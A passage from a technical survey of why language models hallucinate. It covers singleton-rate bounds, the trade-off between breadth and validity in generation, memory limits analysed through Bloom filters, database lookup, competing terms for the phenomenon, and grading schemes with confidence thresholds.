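At $s = 1$ the slope of this expression is $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$, which equals $\delta$, so a slightly smaller $s$ would lower the loss. Training therefore pushes the model toward a slope, and hence a $\delta$, close to zero. The network only has to be flexible enough to make this adjustment, which doesn't require knowing anyone's birthday.

OpenAI's published measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and the match worsened after reinforcement learning. But choosing among four letters is much simpler than generating facts. The theorem also implies errors only for models that remain calibrated, so it doesn't settle how far post-training can reduce errors.

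### Birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%

Getting a number from Theorem 1 requires knowing a classifier's minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues calculate this for arbitrary facts. In their model, each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to all other prompts. Each response in the training data is either that answer or an abstention.

The training data contain nothing about a missing birthday, so the true date can be treated as if it were picked at random after training. Suppose the classifier accepts 10% of the 365 dates for that person. It then rejects the true date with a probability of 90% and accepts 10% of the false ones, so its average error is 50%. If it accepted 60% of the dates, these errors would be 40% and 60%, which also average 50%. Every classifier therefore has an average error of 50% on missing birthdays, and the factor of 2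 in Theorem 1 cancels this half, leaving the full share of birthdays that are missing.

Theorem 2 follows. For birthdays, any algorithm that learns from $N$ examples satisfies, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} + \delta \ \ge\ \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{364} - \kappa(N), \qquad \text{where } \kappa(N) = \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N}.$$

The correction $\kappa(N)$ accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. When the singleton rate is 20%, the bound depends heavily on the amount of data.

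| Training examples | Correction for sample size | Lower bound on the error, before subtracting $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | below zero |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

With 10,000 examples, the correction is larger than the singleton rate, so the theorem gives no information. With 100 million examples, a calibrated base model must give a false date for at least 18% of birthday prompts. This figure assumes that people come up in prompts in the same proportions as in the training data, where famous people dominate. Users who ask mainly about obscure people would see more errors.

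The bound can't be raised much further, because Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error of at most 20.1% with 100 million examples. Their supplement describes this model, which memorises every birthday it has seen. For everyone else, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks one of the 365 dates with equal probability. It makes errors without ever comparing one person with another, so hallucination doesn't require interpolation.

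### Poor models and unusual questions

Kalai and colleagues also apply Theorem 1 to errors that have nothing to do with missing facts. A model may be a poor one for the task, either because no setting of its parameters can represent the right answers or because training found a bad setting. If $\text{opt}$ is the lowest Is-It-Valid error that any model of a given type can reach, and each prompt has one valid response and at least $C-1$ false ones, then

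$$\text{err} \ \ge\ 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}.$$

One example is a trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Its prediction depends only on "out of" in both cases, so it must give the same probabilities. With $C = 2$ and $\text{opt} = 1/2$, it gets at least half of its completions wrong.

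This is also an extreme case of an error caused by similarity. The trigram model represents two different prompts identically, so anything it learns about one carries over to the other. A transformer can tell the two prompts apart, but it may still represent two obscure scientists so similarly that it can't answer correctly about both unless its output changes very sharply between them. Theorem 1 gives the minimum number of errors based on how badly the model separates the cases, and the representations determine which cases it confuses.

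Similarity also helps to explain errors from distribution shift, when users' questions differ from the training text. Kalai and colleagues mention the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which some models may get wrong. It closely resembles ordinary questions about which of two materials is heavier, where "lead" would be correct. Interpolation would predict the answer "lead" here too, whereas the statistics of rare prompts predict only that some mistake is likely.

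### Testing the link between singletons and errors

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact occurred in the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. This gap between the two rates is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

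The bigram models also show where particular errors come from. After a director's name, such a model can pick any genre that followed that name in training, so it could give *Dune: Part Two* the genre of *Sicario*, another film by Denis Villeneuve. The model joins parts of two true records at an item they share, here the director's name. The frequency of the resulting falsehoods is associated with the singleton rate, and their content depends on which items the records share.

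Miao and Kearns then made the models deliberately miscalibrated. In some cases, counting about 6% of the training statements one extra time halved the bigram models' hallucinations. They also fine-tuned small transformers on 10,000 artificial biographies. When the singleton rate was about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training lowered the hallucination rate of T5-small, an older model, by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about level, but would have kept improving without the repetition.

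The theory doesn't explain all of the results. In two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's chatbots, repeating examples at the end increased hallucination. Repeating them at the start reduced it by 8 to 10%, and doing both had little effect. Theorems that hold for any architecture only set a minimum, so they can't explain such differences between architectures.

### The trade-off between breadth and validity

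Repeating some facts makes a model favour them, and Miao and Kearns warn that it may then bring them up too often. A model can always hallucinate less by restricting itself to a few safe statements, so theorists have asked how much variety it has to give up.

This question has been studied in a setting called generation in the limit, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. A language here is an infinite set of strings. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which stands for all true statements, but it isn't told which. Any string outside that true language counts as a hallucination. The learner receives true strings one at a time and has to produce new ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that if the list is countable, meaning its entries can be numbered, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors. But their algorithm may end up producing only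 a vanishing share of the true language.

The learner might have to give up either full breadth or freedom from errors. Suppose, for example, that the true strings are either all whole numbers, including negative ones, or all whole numbers from some unknown lower limit upwards, and that the smallest number seen so far is −7. A cautious learner can name new positive numbers forever without an error. A learner with full breadth must also be able to produce −8, −9 and so on if there is no limit, but these are all false if the limit is −7. A finite set of true examples can never rule out that the smallest number seen is the limit.

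An opponent can exploit this by showing numbers from −7 upwards until the learner settles on −7 as the lower limit, then showing −8, waiting for the learner to settle on −8, and so on. If the opponent eventually shows every integer, there was no lower limit, yet the learner has wrongly settled on one infinitely often.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that the conflict between breadth and avoiding errors is general. The proof assumes that the examples are all true and are drawn independently from a distribution covering the whole language. It also assumes that no learner can reliably identify the true language from the list of candidate languages, which holds for most interesting lists. Under these assumptions, no generator that writes one token at a time can come to produce all the unseen true strings and no false ones, however much data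 it gets. If the generator doesn't have to produce all the unseen true strings, its probability of error can fall exponentially with the number of examples.

Examples of false strings remove the obstacle. If the limit is −7, the learner will eventually see −8 marked as false, and it can assume there is no limit until it sees a number marked false. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that learners given both true and false examples can combine breadth and validity for any countable list. They suggest that feedback in post-training may help for the same reason.

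The result also depends on a very demanding definition of breadth. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes an earlier theorem that measures breadth by density, the share of the true language that the learner covers on average along an ordered list. By this measure, valid generation can always cover at least half of the true language, for any countable list of candidates. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the examples may use up the other half. But an average can hide long stretches with almost no coverage. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) requires substantial coverage in every sufficiently large region. The trade-off then returns, because a generator that covers one possible language best may have to cover another less well.

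Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow the learner to make errors forever, as long as they stay below a given share of its outputs. For every positive rate, they construct a collection of languages that a learner can handle at that rate but at no lower one. For another of their collections, a learner can guarantee covering only a vanishing share of the language however much it hallucinates, and it can cover that share with only finitely many errors. The rate can also be misleading, since a learner can lower it by repeating a true string many times between errors.

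The collections of languages in these theorems are uncountable, so most of the languages in them have no finite description. If every candidate were a language that some computer program could check, the collection would be countable and the learner could avoid permanent errors. The theorems also give the learner unlimited time and mostly assume the worst possible order of examples. They establish that breadth and validity can conflict, but they don't predict a hallucination rate for a model trained on particular texts.

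### When a new statement can be true

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's setting without assuming calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. If those data are all true, a model can hallucinate only by innovating. They prove that the converse almost holds.

Suppose the world contains at most $K$ true statements, and $|U|$ statements are missing from the training data. For any $\varepsilon$ between $K/|U|$ and 1, with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$,

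$$\text{hallucination rate} \ \ge\ \text{innovation rate}\cdot\left(1 - \frac{K}{\varepsilon\,|U|}\right).$$

With a million true statements, a billion unseen statements and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, at least 98% of what the model generates beyond its training data is false. If the model spreads its probability widely over unseen statements, most of it falls on falsehoods, because most of those statements are false. If it concentrates on a single new statement, that statement is almost certainly false, because nothing in the data makes it more likely to be true than the rest.

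The proof assumes regularity, which would make "Raul speaks French" no more likely than "Raul speaks Japanese" even if the model had learned that Raul lives in Paris. Das and Srivastava tested a less arbitrary case with n-gram models trained on customer reviews. The innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate, but the judges decided only whether a text could pass as a review, not whether it was true.

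Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace regularity with a frontier of unseen statements that the data make plausible without settling them. If the frontier statements that a model produces are true with an average probability of $\gamma$, it can expect

$$\frac{\text{discoveries}}{\text{hallucinations}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

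within the frontier. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it makes one discovery per hallucination, and at $\gamma = 0.2$ one for every four. A guess at a missing birthday, with $\gamma = 1/365$, would be right once for every 364 errors. Under the theory, a higher singleton rate leaves more room for both.

To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models to propose materials with given properties. They counted a discovery when a model named the exact formula of a material added to a database after the training data ended. A training example was a singleton if no other example had the same combination of chemical elements. The more singletons the training set contained, the more discoveries the models made, even when every training set had the same number of examples and of element combinations. The researchers also tested one of the models on held-out materials from the same period as the training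 data, and in that test hallucinations rose along with discoveries.

Singletons alone were not enough. A model trained only on changes to DNA sequences discovered far fewer materials, and its success no longer depended on the singleton rate. Training for three or five rounds instead of one also removed the relationship, because miscalibration then grew with the singleton rate. These experiments test the predicted trends rather than the exact bounds because the frontier's probabilities are hard to estimate.

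### How many errors, and which ones

For arbitrary facts, the singleton rate sets a minimum for how often a calibrated base model errs, while similarity may influence which false answer it gives. Calibration limits that influence. If a model gave 73% of its probability to the birthday of the nearest known person, it would be right only about once in 365 times, and training would reduce such misplaced confidence. A calibrated model has to draw on so many people that its guesses are close to the overall distribution of dates, so invented birthdays are a poor source of evidence for interpolation.

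Similarity has more influence on facts that are partly predictable, where it also changes the number of errors. Suppose an unknown novelist's closest neighbours suggest a 73% chance of being French and a 27% chance of being Belgian. If these chances are accurate, a model that answers in the same proportions will be wrong about 39% of the time, while one that picks among 195 countries at random would be wrong more than 99% of the time. Interpolation prevents most of the errors here, and the remaining wrong answers are all "French" or "Belgian".

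The places Kaplan and colleagues invented did more damage when their names looked more like real ones. The number of new facts was the same each time, so counting facts can't explain the difference either.

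## Why does a model of limited size invent facts instead of forgetting them?

Kalai and Vempala suggested that limited memory may cause errors about facts that occur many times in the training data. Limited memory explains why a model loses a fact, but not why it invents one instead of abstaining. Chiang's comparison of a chatbot to a blurry JPEG doesn't explain this either, because a compressed image has to put some colour in every pixel, whereas a chatbot can reply "I don't know".

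Guo and Li (2026) argue in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that confusing some falsehoods with facts can be the most efficient use of limited memory. They study an easier task than a chatbot's. The model only has to score how likely a statement is to be true, its training data contain no errors, and any statement it has not learned counts as false. It never has to guess at unseen facts, so the singleton bound doesn't apply, and with enough memory it could avoid all errors.

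### Testing whether a statement is on the list

Among all plausible statements of some kind, such as every pairing of a name with a birthday, only $n$ are facts. The model gives each statement a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the statement is a fact. Computer scientists call this task membership testing.

The Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970, does the same job with yes-or-no answers. It has a row of bits, all 0 at first, and several hash functions that each map any statement to a position in the row. To store a fact, the filter sets the bits at that fact's positions to 1. It accepts any statement whose positions all contain a 1.

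A Bloom filter accepts a statement if all of the statement's bits are set to 1, so it always accepts a stored fact. It accepts a false statement only if the stored facts happen to have set all of that statement's bits. If half the filter's bits are 1 and there are seven hash functions, this happens with a probability of $(1/2)^7$, or about 0.8%. *The Distributed Bloom Filter* (2019) explains that such a filter can produce false positives but never false negatives. When the filter runs short of space, it still accepts every stored fact, but it also accepts more statements that were never stored.

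Guo and Li prove how much memory any membership tester needs when facts are a tiny share of all plausible statements. The minimum is about

$$n \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N) \ \text{bits}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N) = \sum_x \mu_K(x)\,\log_2 \frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)}.$$

Here $\mu_K(x)$ is the share of facts that get the score $x$, and $\mu_N(x)$ is the share of non-facts that get it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how unusual the facts' scores would be for non-facts. If both groups had the same distribution of scores, every ratio of the two shares would be 1, and the tester would need no memory because it wouldn't distinguish facts from non-facts. The memory needed depends on the number of facts because the tester treats statements as false by default and uses memory only to make each fact an exception.

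### The cost of rejecting falsehoods

A tester that recalls every fact and accepts a fraction $\varepsilon$ of non-facts needs at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per fact. The Bloom filter with seven hash functions uses about 10 bits per fact, while the minimum for its error rate is 7.

| Share of falsehoods accepted | Minimum bits per fact | Falsehoods accepted per fact, with 1,000 plausible statements for each fact | The same, with a million |
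|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | about 100 | about 100,000 |
| 1% | 6.6 | about 10 | about 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | about 1 | about 1,000 |

Each tenfold reduction in the error rate requires another 3.3 bits per fact. If there are 1,000 plausible false statements for each fact, even a tester that rejects 99% of them accepts ten per fact.

Guo and Li's conclusion that eliminating false positives takes infinite memory per fact holds only as the number of plausible statements per fact grows without limit. With 1,000 statements per fact, an exact list of the facts takes about 11.4 bits per fact, not much more than a list with a 0.1% error rate. With a billion, it takes about 31 bits.

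A tester can also save memory by forgetting. With 2 bits of memory per fact, a tester that recalls every fact must accept at least 25% of falsehoods. That minimum falls to 1.6% if it can forget half the facts, and to about one in 27 million if it can forget nine in ten. Limited memory therefore doesn't force a model to invent facts, since it can reject nearly all falsehoods if it forgets enough facts. Whether it forgets or invents depends on what its training penalises. The very small models with low hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience may be forgetting in this way.

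### Why log-loss favours invention

Language models train on log-loss, and Guo and Li apply the same loss to the tester's scores. A fact with the score $\hat x$ has a loss of $-\ln \hat x$, and a non-fact has a loss of $-\ln(1-\hat x)$. They prove that the most memory-efficient tester gives every fact the same score $x^*$, gives a share $q^*$ of the non-facts that score too, and gives the rest zero. It needs $\log_2(1/q^*)$ bits of memory per fact, so with 2 bits per fact, 25% of non-facts again get the same score as facts.

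The table compares this solution with forgetting half the facts, when both use 2 bits per fact. Both rows use the best possible scores when the average loss on facts and the average loss on non-facts are weighted equally.

| | Scores of facts | Scores of non-facts | Loss on facts | Loss on non-facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall every fact | 0.80 | 0.80 for 25%, 0 for 75% | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
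| Forget half | 0.97 for half, 0.34 for half | 0.97 for 1.6%, 0.34 for the rest | 0.56 | 0.46 | 1.02 |

Forgetting facts leads to a higher loss than inventing them because the model can't distinguish a forgotten fact from a falsehood. If it gave both a probability of zero, the loss on the forgotten facts would be infinite, so it has to give every falsehood some probability too. A model that recalls every fact can safely give a probability of zero to anything it doesn't recognise.

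A confidence threshold can't remove these falsehoods afterwards. Since they have exactly the same confidence score as the facts, any threshold that rejects them also rejects the facts.

The model's confidence in its errors depends on how facts and falsehoods are weighted. If falsehoods counted in proportion to their number, with 1,000 for each fact, the best shared score would be about 0.004 instead of 0.80. The model would still confuse a quarter of the falsehoods with facts, but with little confidence. It is unclear which weighting best describes a real language model, because the statements in its pretraining text are not labeled true or false.

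### Random strings and book numbers

To test the theory, Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models had two layers and between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters, or about 0.6 to 2.2 parameters per string. Each training step used all of these strings as facts and an equal number of new random strings as non-facts. Guo and Li also varied the weight of the loss on facts relative to the loss on non-facts.

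Most non-facts scored near zero, but some scored as high as the facts. For the model with one parameter per string, the memory implied by its scores was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for its error rates. In a run with equal weights, that minimum was 1.6 bits per fact. With that much memory, even an ideal tester would mistake about a third of the non-facts for facts.

Giving facts more weight improved recall but sharply increased false positives, so Guo and Li suggest that training should emphasise rejecting non-facts. When facts had little weight, the scores of facts and non-facts spread out instead of gathering at two points as the theorem predicts. The theorem also fit the results less well when facts were common. When facts made up 30% of all strings, memory use was 40 to 45% above the minimum.

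The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with two billion parameters, using LoRA. LoRA freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. The facts were either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. To make false ISBNs, the researchers kept the first four digits of real ones, randomised the next eight and calculated a valid check digit.

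Over twelve runs, memory use was 14 to 22% above the minimum, and some of the false numbers again scored as high as real ones. In one ISBN run, the model stored about 3.4 bits per fact. With that much memory, even an ideal tester would mistake about 9% of false ISBNs for real ones. Pretrained models learned faster than models trained from scratch, but their memory use was no closer to the minimum for ISBNs than for random numbers.

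The false ISBNs were unusually hard to reject because they followed the rules for real ones. Only about 0.02% of random 13-digit numbers have both a valid ISBN prefix (978 or 979) and the right check digit, so a model that had learned these two rules could reject nearly all random numbers without memorising any books. The experiment shows that a pattern doesn't help a model reject falsehoods that fit it, but it provides little evidence about how much patterns help in general.

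### When the model has to answer

In these experiments, the models judged statements that someone else had written. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, consider a model that must always supply an answer. Each fact links a random name to one of ten digits, so storing a fact exactly takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits.

Suppose a model is trained on 500 such facts and has 160 bits of memory. It could store 48 facts exactly and guess the rest, which would give about 93 correct answers. If it instead spreads its memory over all 500 facts with an ideal code, it can answer about 174 correctly. Storing every fact imperfectly therefore gives more correct answers than storing a few exactly. But a model with 48 exact facts could separate the questions it can answer from those it should decline, while a model with 500 imperfect ones may have no clear dividing line.

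Wang and colleagues used LoRA to teach such facts to several models. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B gave the wrong digit for facts it had been trained on. Guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

| Number of facts | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 28,672 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA rank 4 | 5% | 12% | 70% | 88% |
| LoRA rank 64 | 2% | 3% | 11% | 71% |

More trainable parameters delayed the failure, as expected if memory is the limit. However, every run made only ten passes over the facts, and models with more trainable parameters may also learn faster, so some of the errors could come from unfinished training. The test also counted any reply without a digit as wrong, so it can't show whether the models would have tended to abstain.

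### How much memory is left for random facts

Large models don't seem short of space for facts. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style models store about 3.6 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits. At 2 bits per parameter and 10 bits per fact, a model with a billion parameters could store 200 million facts if it stored nothing else.

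A model of limited size also has to store grammar, common phrases and widely repeated facts, which reduce the loss far more than an obscure birthday does. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) argues that a model learns syntax first, then facts in order of frequency, and leaves out whatever exceeds its capacity. Guo and Li describe that paper's experiment with 400,000 invented profiles. A model with 7.2 million parameters got nearly all of the rarest profiles wrong, but its sentences were grammatical. The largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was right only about 40% of the time on entities that appeared four times in training.

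The largest model had more than 600 parameters per profile, so its size is very unlikely to have been the limit. Guo and Li would reply that the limit is the effective memory that training devotes to such facts, which can be far smaller than the parameter count suggests. In their LoRA runs, it was only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter. But effective memory defined this way measures only what the model learned. A low figure could mean that the model was full or that the facts appeared too few times in training, and these problems need different remedies.

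### Which falsehoods pass as facts

Guo and Li's theorem determines how many falsehoods a model confuses with facts, but not which ones. It assumes that facts are selected at random and treats all non-facts alike, so a non-fact's similarity to a fact makes no difference. Bloom filters behave the same way. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures* (2018) notes that a Bloom filter's false-positive rate is the same for anything it hasn't stored. A misspelling of a stored name is therefore no more likely to cause a false positive than gibberish.

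Language models' errors are less random, as Lu and colleagues' wrong answers of the right type and Kaplan and colleagues' realistic place names showed.

A learned Bloom filter is a better comparison. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2017) proposes a filter that learns the differences between the stored items and everything else, differences that ordinary filters ignore. If the stored items share a pattern, the filter can save memory by learning it, and *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (2019) notes that it may then need less memory than the minimum for an ordinary filter. The items it wrongly accepts should tend to fit the pattern too.

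Language models save memory in a similar way. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on invented biographies. The more often family members shared a birthplace, address and occupation, the fewer parameters a model needed to recall them. Wang and colleagues found the same effect when ten questions depended on one underlying fact. With 8,192 questions, the error rate was 9%, compared with 45% when each question had an independent answer.

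A network can save memory by storing once that a family lives in Lyon, but it may then also place in Lyon a cousin who lives elsewhere, or one who doesn't exist. Lossy compression and interpolation both contribute to this error, because limited memory favors shared storage and similarity determines what the network stores together. *Representation in large language models* (2025) suggests that models may form their representations through compression. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) likens hallucinations to the false memories that form in memory networks, such as Hopfield networks, when stored facts interfere with one another.

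Still, compression errors and interpolation can each occur without the other. A Bloom filter makes compression errors without using similarity, and a network with plenty of memory can interpolate if it has learned a smooth function. Guo and Li's experiments could help separate the two. Guo and Li report how many random strings their transformers wrongly accepted, but not whether those strings resembled the stored ones. If the accepted strings did, similarity would influence errors even where there was no pattern to learn.

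### Looking facts up

A model that looks facts up doesn't have to store them in its parameters, so its memory no longer limits how many it can recall. It only has to write a query and copy the result. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer with at most eight layers can do this for a database with any number of names. In their experiments, models that memorised facts needed about eight more parameters for each additional fact. Models that used a database stopped needing more parameters at around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, these models tended to memorise the answers instead of learning to look them up.

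In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) built database lookups into pretraining. They extracted 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia text and inserted a query before each one. The training loss excluded the values that the database returned, so the model was under little pressure to memorise them. Their 382-million-parameter model matched the factual precision of Llama 2 7B, an older model about 18 times its size. A failed lookup also gives the system an explicit, easily detected sign that it lacks a fact.

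A lookup can still go wrong, as the HalluHard tests with web search showed. Zhao and colleagues' database also matches queries by similarity, accepting any entry whose vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to the query's. A question about a person missing from the database could therefore return the birthday of someone with a similar name.

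## Is hallucination a distinct failure, and can training remove it?

When DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, it used the same process as when it gives Einstein's birthday correctly. Some researchers therefore deny that hallucination is a separate kind of event. Others count it as ordinary statistical error, or divide it into several failures with different causes. Researchers also disagree about whether training can remove hallucination, or whether a language model will always need an external check on its answers.

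### Dreams, bullshit and confabulation

In a December 2023 social media post, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that hallucinating is all that language models do. He described their outputs as dreams started by prompts. Most are useful, and people call them hallucinations only when they are false. Karpathy still thought that developers should fix the problem in assistants, which are larger systems built around the models and can look things up or compare several of their own answers.

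The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater object to the word "hallucination" in *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), because it suggests that a model misperceives the world and tries to report what it perceives. They prefer "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for what people say when they don't care whether it is true, unlike liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. A base model fits this description quite well, since its training loss has no term for truth. But the description then covers everything the model writes, so it doesn't distinguish Einstein's correct birthday from Kalai's wrong one.

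Another candidate is "confabulation", the term in neurology for when patients with memory damage fill gaps with false memories without meaning to deceive anyone. The word avoids any suggestion of perception and suits the interpolation argument, in which something plausible fills a gap. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, who developed semantic entropy, use it more narrowly for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. This definition covers Kalai's three birthdays but not a misconception that a model repeats every time. Hicks and colleagues reject "confabulation" too, because it implies that something exceptional happens when the output is false.

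Experiments can test whether anything exceptional happens inside a model when it hallucinates. If true and false answers differed only in whether they matched the world, nobody could tell them apart by looking inside the network. Cheang and colleagues separated them fairly well when the subject's name had little influence on the false answer, but poorly when the false answer came from a strong, misleading association. The view that one process produces both kinds of answer is therefore nearly right for a model that gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, but wrong for many answers about people the model has learned almost nothing about.

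### One kind of error or several

Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as errors in binary classification, which statisticians have studied for decades. Their classification theorem requires only a set of plausible falsehoods, which count as errors regardless of cause. In the 2026 version of the work, they present this as a way to avoid disputes over definitions, such as how to judge a response with several vague claims.

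Errors can have very different causes. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks a model to decrypt a message. If the encryption is secure, a calibrated base model trained on correct decryptions will nearly always give a wrong one, because no efficient algorithm can find the right one. Interpolation doesn't help, since similar-looking ciphertexts can encode unrelated messages. When a model gets a birthday wrong, the cause is a missing fact, but both errors count equally in the theorem.

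*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates hallucinations that occur because the model's parameters don't contain the answer from those that occur even though they do. The second kind appeared across the models and datasets tested. Different models also hallucinated on different questions, so the paper recommends building a separate training set for each model's detector. For example, one model may not have learned Kalai's birthday, while another has learned it but retrieves it incorrectly, and calling both errors "hallucination" would hide that difference.

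Other taxonomies divide the errors further. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) adopts an existing division into missing facts, outdated knowledge and faulty reasoning, and adds questions about a value missing from a supplied document. It also separates confident errors from errors expressed with suitable doubt, which a test of accuracy alone scores the same.

Measuring only calibration can be just as misleading. Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, reports a calibration error based on the confidence that models state. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect calibration score by answering every question wrongly and stating 0% confidence each time. A model that was always right but always stated 0% would get the worst possible score, although it never hallucinated.

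These divisions are consistent with the classification theorem, which gives a total but leaves open how to split it. They matter for choosing a remedy, because a model that lacks a fact has to look it up or abstain, while one that has learned it may only need help retrieving it.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's best answer is correct. Then

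$$\text{expected score if it answers} = p\cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p, \qquad \text{expected score if it abstains} = 0.$$

If wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever $p$, the probability that the guess is right, is above zero. A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 people it has learned nothing about can expect to get nearly three right, while it would score zero by saying it doesn't know.

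Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, a broken repair and an admission of failure both score zero. The exception was WildBench, which scores replies out of ten. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. So even on WildBench, "I don't know" could score lower than a reply containing hallucinations.

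Results from two of OpenAI's smaller models show how this affects a ranking. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to guess when unsure.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
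| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models must guess, GPT-5-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

The table also shows that GPT-5-mini answered about 62 percentage points more of the questions when told to guess, roughly 6 points correctly and 56 incorrectly. By abstaining, it therefore lost about a quarter of the correct answers it could have given, but it avoided nearly ten errors for each correct answer lost. More than half of the answers it chose to give were still wrong.

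A simple version of the incentive argument doesn't easily explain why one developer released both models. The same public leaderboards rewarded guessing in both cases, yet one model abstained on 3% of the questions and the other on 63%. Grading can discourage developers from training a cautious model, but it doesn't prevent them. The proof shows what would maximise a test score, but it doesn't establish how much developers care about that score.

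### Confidence targets

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. For a chosen threshold $t$, the model gets 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for an error. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$. A model that wants the highest score should answer only if its chance of being right is above the threshold.

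| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 text misprints the penalty for $t = 0.75$ as 2, and the 2026 version gives the correct figure, 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile above 67% confidence, so a model that was 70% sure would gain by ignoring the instruction. The 2026 version also describes an equivalent scheme in which errors lose no points and abstaining earns $t$ points, or 75% credit in this case.

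Penalising errors is an old idea, used in several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also suggest telling the model the penalty, and adding penalties to the main benchmarks instead of building more special tests for hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best when it is high, and a model that guesses more scores best when it is low. A model that is told the penalty can adjust how readily it answers, so one model can score best at every penalty level. They call this behavioural calibration, and an examiner can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across penalty levels.

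Behavioural calibration differs from the calibration in their theorem, which concerns how well a model's probabilities match its training text. An assistant that abstains where the training text would name a date is badly calibrated as a predictor of that text, but it can still be behaviourally calibrated if it answers only when it is likely to be right.

A confidence target limits errors without removing them. A model that answers whenever it is more than 75% sure may still be wrong on up to a quarter of its answers, even if its confidence is accurate. A higher target lowers that share, but the model then withholds more correct answers.

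### What stating the penalty changed

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a grader would reward developers for adopting a simple method against hallucination. In this method, the model answers a question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Newer models have since replaced the four they tested.

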